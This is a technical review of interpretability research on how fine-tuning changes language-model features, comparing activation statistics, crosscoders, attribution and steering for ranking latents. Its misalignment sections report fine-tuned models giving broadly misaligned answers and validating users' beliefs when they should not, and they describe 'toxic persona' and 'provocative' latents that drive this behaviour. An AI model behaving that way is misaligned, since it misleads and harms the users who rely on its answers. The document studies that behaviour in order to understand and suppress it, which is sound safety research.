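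The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. These SAEs keep the 100 strongest latents on each token, so roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same in both models. Some of the turnover probably comes from the cutoff, because a small change can move a latent from 100th place to 101st and set its activation to zero.

The team's case study of refusal is better evidence that old latents acquire new roles. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they computed the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They selected the 64 base-SAE latents whose activation rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five latents appeared in both sets. They approximated the refusal direction as closely as possible with each set and used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

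| Latents chosen from | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safety score after removing the approximation | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 0.7 | below 5% |

The safety score, the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, was 1.0 without intervention. The dictionary was the same for both models, so the difference between the two sets of latents reflects changed activation. Some of that change may come from the text, because the chat model received its usual formatting and the base model received a plain template. The interventions also ran only on the chat model, so they don't compare its downstream response with the base model's.

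*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion with another frozen dictionary. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks and compared the model's states on held-out examples before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average cosine similarities in layer 22.

| Task | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
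| Math word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety training | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right, because high raw similarity doesn't mean that the features have stayed the same. Suppose that every internal state is the sum of a constant component of length 5 and, at right angles to it, a component of length 1 that carries the details of the text. If fine-tuning replaces the second component with another of the same length at right angles to both, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is still 25/26, or about 0.96.

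Low latent similarity can also exaggerate a change. These SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, so with a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.02 to 0.98 switches the latent off. Chopra argues that any change in the latents reflects a genuine shift in the model, since the SAE is frozen. The model's state must have shifted, but the frozen SAE may represent a small shift as a large change in latents, or represent the new state badly. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning would help to detect a bad fit.

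To test the fit directly, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two language models for five generations on text from the previous generation, alongside control models trained on the same amount of real text. They applied the original SAE to each generation, first frozen and then after fine-tuning it on that generation's activations. The frozen SAE's reconstructions steadily worsened relative to the control, except in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, where they stayed largely stable. Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the difference, which means that much of the decline came from an outdated dictionary.

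However, good reconstruction did not restore the individual latents. In Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only the one, two or five most informative latents still performed worse than in the control, while those that used all the latents performed about as well. The information was still present but spread across more latents. In Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the dictionary mostly fixed this.

Gupte and colleagues explain the possibility with a simplified linear dictionary. If W holds the dictionary's directions and Q is a rotation, then the rotated dictionary WQ spans the same space and gives the same reconstruction, but the activations change from z to Qᵀz. This rotation can make a latent seem to lose importance. Suppose two latents have activations (1, 0) and sensitivities (1, 0), so the first has an attribution of 1. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees can change the activations and the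 sensitivities to (0.71, 0.71) each, which gives each latent an attribution of 0.5. The first latent's attribution has halved, although the network has not changed and the total attribution is still 1.

Training a new SAE for each model doesn't avoid this problem. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that two SAEs can learn different concepts even when trained on the same model and data. One safeguard is to compare a whole group of related latents, or the total effect along a direction chosen independently of the dictionary. Another is to repeat the analysis with several dictionaries and check whether the same feature loses importance in each.

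### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder can also learn a single dictionary for two models. It computes one activation f for each latent from both models' states, but gives the latent a separate direction in each model. If the direction in one model has a length near zero, the latent appears to exist only in the other. Because the models share f, consistently weaker activation after fine-tuning would show up as a change in the dictionary. For example, a latent that is always half as active would have a direction half as long in the fine-tuned model.

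*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways a latent can falsely appear to be new in a chat model. In complete shrinkage, the base model also uses the feature, but more weakly, and the training penalty on the lengths of directions pushes the latent's base-model direction to zero. In latent decoupling, the base model also represents the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it there with other latents.

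Their check, latent scaling, asks how much of the latent's chat direction is present in the base model's states. For each model it finds the multiplier β that brings β × f × d closest to the state h across many tokens, where d is the latent's chat direction. The least-squares solution is

β = Σ f × (d · h) / (‖d‖² × Σ f²)

The ratio of β in the base model to β in the chat model is near 0 for a latent that is new in the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. If the values are 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, and the supposedly new latent was largely present before fine-tuning. To find out which error occurred, the researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the state. A high ratio in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct indicates shrinkage, while a high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

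Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 latents that a standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model showed at least one of the two errors. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents, instead of penalizing the lengths of their directions, largely avoided both.

They also checked whether the latents mattered for behavior. They added groups of latents to the base model's state, ran the chat model's later layers, and measured how much this closed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. In the improved crosscoder, adding the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latent scaling identified the more important latents, but the length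 of the base direction did not. The downstream weights stayed fixed, as in other activation swaps.

For a feature that fine-tuning seems to have removed, the check would be reversed, using the feature's direction in the base model to look for it in the fine-tuned model's states. Minder and colleagues concentrated on latents that seemed new and left those that seemed lost largely unexplored. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), give a reason to doubt apparent losses. They consistently found almost equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in both models. They suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when a feature activates, so that the crosscoder lists the old and new versions separately. Counting the latents found only in the base model as lost features would then include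 some that had only been altered.

Latent scaling would detect some of these cases, but it measures only whether a direction is present in the model's states, not whether the later layers still respond to it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that activates in different circumstances.

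## Ranking features behind misaligned answers

Fine-tuning can change thousands of features, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Several studies have tried to identify the features behind emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o fine-tuned to answer coding requests with insecure code gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

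To find the features responsible for misaligned answers, one OpenAI study ranks features by how much their activation changed, and another ranks them by attribution. Most of these features gain importance rather than lose it, but the same arithmetic applies to gains and losses.

### Shortlisting by activation difference

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance. They had an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the base model, and they narrowed these down in three steps:

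1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000.
2. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten latents that caused the most misalignment at that strength made up the final list.

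The strongest latent, which the team called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Among the shortlisted latents, how much a latent's activation rose was a poor guide to how well it would steer. The toxic persona ranked 10th by activation increase, and the next four latents on the final list ranked 89th, 31st, 55th and 340th. None of the nine latents ranked above the toxic persona made the list. The choice of texts also mattered, because two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000 when the team ranked latents on the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts. A search based on those examples would not have tested them.

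*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, which helps exclude features that shift only because of the subject matter. From the latents with the largest shifts, it selected about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered, but a latent's rank by activation shift did not correlate with how well it steered the model.

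In three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same high-shift lists. These caused misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the latents chosen by description. A large shift in activation was therefore far from enough to identify the latents that steer well. But every latent in this comparison had a large shift, so the comparison doesn't show whether such latents steer better than those whose activation barely changed.

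### Ranking by attribution in a single model

The latents whose activation changes most don't necessarily cause the unwanted behavior, so a shortlist based on activation can miss the most influential ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing developed their method to address this. Comparing activations also requires two closely related models, while their method needs only one, as long as it sometimes misbehaves. They sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behavior and one without. They then calculate each latent's attribution for both completions and rank the latents by the difference, averaged over many pairs.

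They tried this on 35 pairs of completions from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and on 148 pairs from another model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference and, for comparison, the 100 whose activation differed most between that model and a separate, aligned one.

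They then steered the misbehaving model away from each latent and the aligned model toward it. For both behaviors and in both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behavior, and its latents had a larger effect on average.

This is good evidence that attribution produces a better shortlist for steering. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from including sensitivity, because the attribution ranking also uses completions already sorted into good and bad, and the activation ranking doesn't.

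The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering the aligned models toward it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the aligned model in that case showed no misaligned behavior before steering.

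### What each ranking measures

The two rankings measure different parts of a feature's importance. The argument here is derived from the published formulas, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't make it.

Let C be the completion with the unwanted behavior and C′ the one without it. On prompt token t, let x be the latent's activation relative to its baseline, and let s(C) be its sensitivity, the change in the log-probability of C per unit of activation. The attribution difference is the average over the prompt's tokens of

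x × s(C) − x × s(C′) = x × [s(C) − s(C′)]

The same x appears in both terms because the completions share a prompt. In this kind of language model, a token's internal state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the completion cannot change the activations on the prompt. The activation part of the difference is therefore zero, and the whole difference comes from sensitivity, weighted by the shared activation.

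Both sensitivities come from the same weights and internal states and differ only because they refer to different outputs, so a gap between them does not mean that the later layers have changed. The attribution difference is the ordinary attribution for a single score, the log-probability of C minus that of C′. It estimates how much the feature shifts the odds toward the bad completion.

The formula has two less obvious consequences:

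- A latent can score highly by being less active than usual. If a helpful feature lowers the odds of a bad completion and is below its baseline, both factors are negative and their product is positive.
- A latent gets no credit for activity that begins during the answer. If the first harmful sentence activates a feature that keeps the rest of the answer harmful, an average over prompt tokens will miss it.

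The activation-difference ranking does not account for sensitivity. Like stage-wise diffing, it therefore misses any change on fixed texts that is confined to the layers after the SAE. The steering step measures a downstream response, but only for latents already on the shortlist.

Three invented latents show how much the rankings can differ. The "sensitivity difference" column is s(C) − s(C′), which a ranking by gradient alone would use.

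| Latent | Rise in activation after fine-tuning | Activation above baseline | Sensitivity difference | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 5 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Violent threats | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Outrage | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The format latent ranks first by activation change, although it has almost no influence on which completion the model gives. The violent threats latent ranks first by gradient, although it is barely active. The outrage latent ranks first by attribution because it is both active and influential.

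The outrage latent's high attribution still doesn't show how fine-tuning changed it. Its activation in the aligned model would be 2.9. If the sensitivity difference in that model were 0.1, its attribution would have risen from 0.29 to 1.5, almost entirely because of greater sensitivity. If the sensitivity difference were already 0.5, its attribution would have started at 1.45 and barely changed. The latent gets the same rank in both cases because the ranking uses only one model.

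A researcher could tell these histories apart by calculating the attribution difference in both models on the same prompts and completions, then splitting each latent's change into an activation part and a sensitivity part. But the completions would come from only one of the models, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that attribution works best on a model's own completions, since the aim is to find what caused them.

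Two results from Wang and colleagues show why the split would be useful. When incorrect answers made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona's activation rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In another experiment, they took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it further on correct health advice. Misalignment almost disappeared, while the toxic persona's activation fell but stayed above its original level. The later layers may respond only when the activation passes some threshold, or the extra training may have made them less responsive, but activations alone can't distinguish these explanations.

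### What steering can confirm

Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose attribution to find latents that actually caused a completion, but they recommend the gradient for finding latents that steer well. Steering is therefore an odd way to check an attribution ranking, since it mainly shows what effects a latent can have. They also didn't compare attribution with ranking by the gradient alone, which might have done at least as well on this test.

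Steering with a latent can produce effects that the latent never has in normal use. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues steered an aligned model toward one latent and got misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced them at most 35% of the time. The steering result is larger than the whole effect of fine-tuning, so it can't be an estimate of how much the latent contributed to that effect.

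Steering a misaligned model away from a latent comes closer to testing whether the latent causes the misalignment than steering a model toward it does, and the two tests don't always agree. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, steering away from the latents that best induced misalignment did not consistently remove it across models fine-tuned on different subjects. Even when steering away works, the result is ambiguous, because the researcher may subtract more of the feature than was there.

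A more direct check would be to ablate each shortlisted latent on the prompt and measure how the odds of the two completions change. The attribution difference estimates this change. For 100 latents and 35 pairs, the check would take only 3,500 comparisons.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say whether they tested steering on the same prompts they used for the ranking. Wang and colleagues used the same prompts for both steps, so their chosen latents may look more effective than they would on new prompts.

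### Features that fine-tuning suppresses

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the activation-difference method in reverse, examining the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest fall is most active at the start of the assistant's replies and seems to represent its usual helpful manner. Steering toward this latent reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models.

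The later layers of the misaligned models therefore still respond to this feature. As with the toxic neurons in GPT2-medium, the result doesn't show that these layers respond as strongly as before. The researchers used the same steering strength for all the latents, which may have been larger than the activation that fine-tuning removed.

Steering the original model away from many of the latents that were best at restoring good behavior caused only limited misalignment. In the study's interpretation, these latents are protective features, unlike persona features, which drive misalignment. This would explain the asymmetry, because removing a protection does little harm when the model has no strong tendency to misbehave. A suppressed feature can therefore look unimportant in the original model and still matter a great deal in the fine-tuned one.

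### Blocking latents during training

Another way to test a latent's role is to prevent fine-tuning from changing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in *BLOCK-EM* while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. They shortlisted latents by activation shift, then used steering to select 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During training, they penalized the model whenever one of these latents' activations was further in the harmful direction than in the base model on the same text.

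Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a much stronger one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent under the stronger penalty. With the moderate penalty, the model still learned to give bad financial advice about as well as without the penalty. Penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only by activation shift, reduced misalignment partially at most. These results are stronger evidence than steering that the chosen latents matter, because the experiment interferes with the training that normally produces the behavior.

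However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty on these latents. They then found other latents in the same layer that could steer the model, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. A feature may therefore cause much of a behavior in one training run and be replaceable in another.

Further experiments give some evidence about whether the change lies upstream or downstream of the SAE, which is applied to the output of layer 20 of 32. When the researchers froze all the later layers during training, misalignment fell from 38% without the penalty to 3% with a strong one. The 38% is close to the 40% they got when every layer could change, so emergent misalignment apparently doesn't require changes to the later layers' weights. Those weights may still change when training allows it, and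 the later layers' response to a particular latent can shift even when their weights are frozen.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also studied a model in which misalignment had returned after long training. As it generated each token of an answer, they replaced its state at layer 20 with the base model's state. This eliminated the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. The retrained later layers therefore produce acceptable answers when they receive the base model's states. But as in the unlearning experiments, the patched states include the effects of the donor model's earlier processing, so the test can't show whether the later layers have become more or less sensitive to any one feature.

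## Activation statistics compared with measured interventions

In the misalignment studies, a latent's rank by change in activation was a poor guide to how well it steered. Researchers often look for the latents behind a behavior by running a model on many prompts and checking which activations rise and fall with the output, then steering or ablating those latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked more generally whether the way a latent's activation varies with the output predicts how changing the latent affects the output.

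Arad and colleagues found two latents in Gemma 2 models whose activation statistics are a poor guide to the effect of steering with them. One activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, meaning that 82% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among the 20 tokens its direction promotes. Its output score, based on how probable those tokens become when the latent is strongly activated, is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school". The other latent promotes the word "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair. In general, input scores were high in the first half of the network, and output scores were high in the last third.

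*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behavior is not the best way to steer. *Decodability is Not Causality* traces the issue back to research on amnesic probing, in which researchers delete the information a probe finds and measure the effect on the model's behavior. Probe accuracy did not necessarily correlate with how much the task depended on that information.

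### What observed activations leave open

Suppose a network's internal state has two entries, and a researcher records it on two prompts. The states are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the output scores are 1 and 3. Because the second entry is zero on both prompts, these records fit both network A, whose score equals the first entry, and network B, whose score equals the first entry plus five times the second. If the researcher then steers by adding 1 to the second entry, the score stays the same in network A and rises by 5 in network B.

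Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the average edit moves the state even partly in a direction along which the observed states never vary, the observations are compatible with any attribution, positive or negative. Correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests and probe coefficients can't determine the attribution, because each has the same value for network A as for network B.

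The proof allows a very broad class of networks, so it concerns what can be inferred from the observations alone. Anyone with the weights knows which network they have and can compute the gradient.

In the team's tests, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions covered by the observed states. This is partly because the team compared prompts in groups of at most 11, and 11 states can differ along at most ten directions. With more prompts, the observed states would cover more directions, and the proof might no longer apply. Activation statistics could still mislead, for reasons the team explains in its other main result.

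### Three sources of the gap

To compare a statistic with an intervention, we have to use the statistic to predict the intervention's effect. Guo and colleagues measure how far the state at the prompt's last token extends along the latent's direction, and fit a line that predicts the output score from this measurement. The probe's prediction, P, is the line's slope multiplied by the average change that an intervention makes to the measurement. The attribution, A, is the edit multiplied by the gradient, averaged over prompts. Here A estimates the change that an intervention causes, so for ablation its sign is the opposite of the feature's contribution.

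Let G be the average gradient and u the average edit to the state. Let v be the change in the whole state that normally accompanies a shift of this size in the quantity the probe reads. Then

P − A = (P − v · G) + (v · G − u · G) − (A − u · G)

The equation is always true because it adds and subtracts the same quantities. Each bracket isolates a different reason the probe and the attribution can disagree, and Guo and colleagues give a small example of each.

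| Term | Observed states | Output score | Edit | P | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, P − v · G | −1 and 1 | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, v · G − u · G | two entries that are always equal | the second entry | add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, A − u · G | 0 and 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the response is curved. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

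The omitted-variable term arises when an intervention changes one variable but the probe learned from data in which several variables change together. In the example, the later layers use only the second entry. The first entry predicts the output perfectly because it always equals the second, but changing it alone does not affect the output. The term also covers edits at tokens the probe does not read.

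The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity vary together across prompts. Steering by a fixed amount makes the same edit on every prompt, so the covariance is zero. Ablation removes whatever activation is present, so the edit differs from prompt to prompt. In the example, ablation changes only the prompt with a sensitivity of 1, and the attribution is −1. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average sensitivity of 0.5 would give an effect of only −0.5.

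That example also shows that we can't tell from a gap between P and A which is closer to the truth. Setting the state to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0 on one prompt and changes nothing on the other, for an average effect of −0.5. The probe predicts this exactly, but the attribution is twice the measured effect because the response is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 2 and 0. Only real interventions can show which prediction is better in practice.

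### Predicting steering and ablation

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks covered word puzzles, simple arithmetic, and facts such as capitals and languages. The output score was the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. The team randomly assigned 7,063 prompts to selecting latents and 1,755 to evaluating them. They selected most of the latents with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how much each latent helps to predict the output while accounting for correlations between latents.

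They then ablated the selected latents one at a time and compared the measured effects with both predictions. The signs below cover only ablations that had some effect.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
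| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient clearly outperforms the probe, but the scoring makes the probe look worse than it is. The probe predicts the correct sign less often than random guessing would because the team counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever a latent is inactive at the last token. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens largely avoided this problem. Their sign still disagreed with the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, and their predicted effects were typically several times larger than the attribution's. The gradient predicted signs better than sizes in the Gemma models, where its correlation with the measured effects was only about 0.6, compared with more than 0.9 in the other two models.

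For steering, the team chose latents with large probe coefficients and moved the state a quarter of a standard deviation along each latent's direction. The attribution matched the sign of the measured effect for all 380 latent-task pairs, and its size was almost exactly right. This is closer to a check on the calculations than a test of attribution, because attribution is the slope of the response and such small steps measure that slope. The probe's failure is more informative. Its coefficient was typically about 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

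The attribution matches the measured effect less closely as the steering step grows. When the team steered the FDFI-selected latents by each one's maximum activation, the attribution still had the correct sign in about 95% to 98% of cases, but the measured effect differed from it by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases. At five times the maximum activation, the effect differed by that much in 65% to 74% of cases.

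### When activation and sensitivity vary together

For ablation, the attribution has a part based on the average activation a and the average sensitivity g, and a part based on their covariance, which is what made separate averages misleading in the invented two-text example. At a single token position, the size of the covariance part relative to the other is

|correlation of a and g| × (standard deviation of a / mean of a) × (standard deviation of g / |mean of g|)

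When a latent is sparse, the covariance between its activation and its downstream sensitivity can be large relative to the product of their means. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, which is about 10 times the mean. If the standard deviation of the sensitivity equals its mean, a correlation of 0.2 between activation and sensitivity makes the covariance about twice the product of the means.

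The covariance part was larger for 52% of the selected latent-task pairs in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it reversed the sign of the estimate in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of cases, respectively, and improved the predictions in every model. In GPT-2, the average error fell from 0.054 with an average gradient to 0.026 with each prompt's own gradient.

Some of these large covariances may be noise, because the prompt groups were small. After correcting for the number of tests, the team could distinguish the covariance from zero in 24 of 46 cases in GPT-2 but only 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B. The choice of latents matters too. The covariance part was larger only 3% to 4% of the time among Gemma latents selected for large probe coefficients and active at the last token on at least 10% of prompts.

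The covariance accounts for only 2% to 11% of the combined size of the terms that separate the probe from the attribution. Curved responses and omitted variables contribute much more. But someone who already has gradients doesn't need the probe, and the covariance is the main thing they would miss by averaging activations and gradients separately.

### Choosing latents to ablate

Guo and colleagues also tested whether attribution leads to different choices of latents. They used six rules to select sets of up to ten latents, ablated each set on held-out prompts, and measured the size of the average effect. They designed this comparison after seeing the study's aggregate results, and it covered 28 combinations of model and task.

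The sets selected by attribution had a larger effect than those selected by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28. They had a larger effect than sets selected by the difference between group averages in 24, and than the FDFI sets in 23. The advantage over FDFI is uncertain, because the interval that allows for variation between tasks includes zero and the average difference in Gemma-2-2B favored FDFI.

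The test's design also favors attribution. The attribution rule selects the set of latents with the largest combined effect, so the selected latents push the answer in the same direction. Ranking latents by the absolute size of a correlation can mix those that raise the answer's probability with those that lower it, and their effects then cancel when the researcher ablates them together. Guo and colleagues point out that an intervention with a larger effect is not always better.

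The worked example uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first of 39 raises this only to 0.353. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this edit to the state is only a quarter as large as the first. In standardized units, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the measured values of 0.015 and 0.201.

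The team chose this example afterwards, using a rule that the attribution set had to do better than the FDFI set. Only this case qualified, and they present it as an illustration rather than as evidence for either ranking. A companion prompt about Italy shows a limit of the method. The predicted effects of ablating each of the ten latents chosen by attribution added up to a 0.316 increase in the score, but ablating them together lowered it by 0.066.

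### How activation size affects an attribution ranking

Attribution can rank a latent highly even when the output is not very sensitive to it. Gu and colleagues studied DINOv3, a network that divides an image into patches and computes a summary of the whole image. They ranked the patch latents that support one feature of this summary. Each latent's score was the absolute value of its activation times sensitivity, summed over the patches that mattered most. The eight highest-scoring latents are listed below.

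| Rank by attribution | Attribution score | Average activation | Average sensitivity | Rank by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.14 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 2 | 24.86 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 146 |
| 3 | 18.21 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 4 | 16.43 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 51 |
| 5 | 10.13 | 77.92 | 0.005 | 71 |
| 6 | 7.02 | 19.03 | 0.007 | 37 |
| 7 | 6.06 | 11.48 | 0.005 | 99 |
| 8 | 5.91 | 56.13 | 0.003 | 203 |

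The second-ranked latent is only 146th by sensitivity and ranks so high because its activation is very large. Among these eight latents, the largest activation is about 30 times the smallest, but the largest sensitivity is only about five times the smallest. Activation therefore affects their ranking more than sensitivity does, although these are the top latents for a single feature and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

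Average activation and average sensitivity don't fully explain the ranking. Their product is about 0.20 for the fourth-ranked latent and 0.39 for the fifth, yet the fourth has the higher attribution. If both averages cover the same patches, the difference must come from covariance, with the fourth latent's activation more concentrated than the fifth's on patches where sensitivity is high.

Ranking by sensitivity alone isn't a good alternative. When Gu and colleagues chose the 128 most sensitive latents, 96% of them were inactive in all the selected patches. Steering with these latents produced larger responses at low strengths but became unstable sooner.

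Attribution also reflected more than activation size. Steering the latents with the highest attribution changed the summary feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active latents. The edits to the top latents were about four times larger, but the response per unit of edit was still about ten times as strong.

Even when activation dominates the ranking, changes in attribution may come mainly from sensitivity. Attribution is the product of the two, so halving either one halves it. The same absolute change in sensitivity has a larger effect on the attribution of a strongly active latent. If sensitivity fell by 0.002 on every patch, attribution would drop by about 0.48 per patch for the second-ranked latent and by about 0.02 for the seventh. A slight retraining of the later layers could therefore change attribution mostly for the latents with the largest activations.

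### Applying the result to two models or two sets of texts

Guo and colleagues studied each model separately. Their three terms explain why a probe and an attribution disagree within one model, but not why an attribution differs between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Their result does give a reason not to use correlations for that comparison. In the earlier example, two entries are always equal, but only the second affects the output. If fine-tuning made them vary independently, the probe's coefficient for the first would fall from 1 to 0. The first entry's attribution was zero all along, so the fall would wrongly suggest a complete loss of importance. New texts could cause the same fall with no change to the weights.

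The mix of texts can also change a coefficient. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, answer and length. When they pooled the groups within a task, differences between groups typically accounted for 63% to 82% of a probe's coefficient. Two sets of texts with different proportions of each group could therefore give different coefficients even if the latent worked the same way on every prompt.

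To study a change between two models, a researcher also needs gradients from the second model on the same texts and the text-by-text split. Finding out whether the later layers' weights are responsible for the change also requires the hybrid runs described earlier. Comparing two sets of texts in one model doesn't require hybrid runs, but the researcher still has to keep the change in covariance as a separate term.

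The estimates also have to be accurate enough in both models. Zhang and Wang propose checking this without running every intervention. They calculate the curvature of the response along the edit and use it to estimate the leading error. Calculating the curvature takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. Dividing the size of the error by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

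For the S-shaped response from the start, the check can identify an unreliable gradient estimate, but correcting for curvature doesn't always make the estimate accurate. At an activation of 4, the gradient predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.071. The curvature adds another 0.136, which gives a reliability score of about 1.9 and correctly marks the gradient estimate as untrustworthy. The corrected estimate is a fall of 0.207, still less than half the true fall of 0.482. At an activation of 1, the score is only about 0.23, and the corrected estimate of 0.242 is close to the true fall of 0.231.

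## Choosing and testing features on inputs unlike the training data

Researchers often search for features on inputs they picked to provoke a behavior, such as toxic prompts or questions likely to produce misaligned answers. The training data may contain few inputs like these. Sometimes the input is a real prompt of a kind that the model's training, or its latest stage, didn't cover. Other times the researcher creates an unfamiliar input or internal state by masking words, ablating a feature or steering. The model's behavior on unfamiliar prompts matters in itself because users may type them, while a state that only an intervention can produce is useful only as evidence about the states the model reaches on its own.

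### Training with an instruction to misbehave

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the fine-tuning examples that asks for a trait they don't want, then leave it out when they deploy the model. The training prompts therefore deliberately differ from the test prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that read "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without this prompt, the new model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals.

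In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model kept almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

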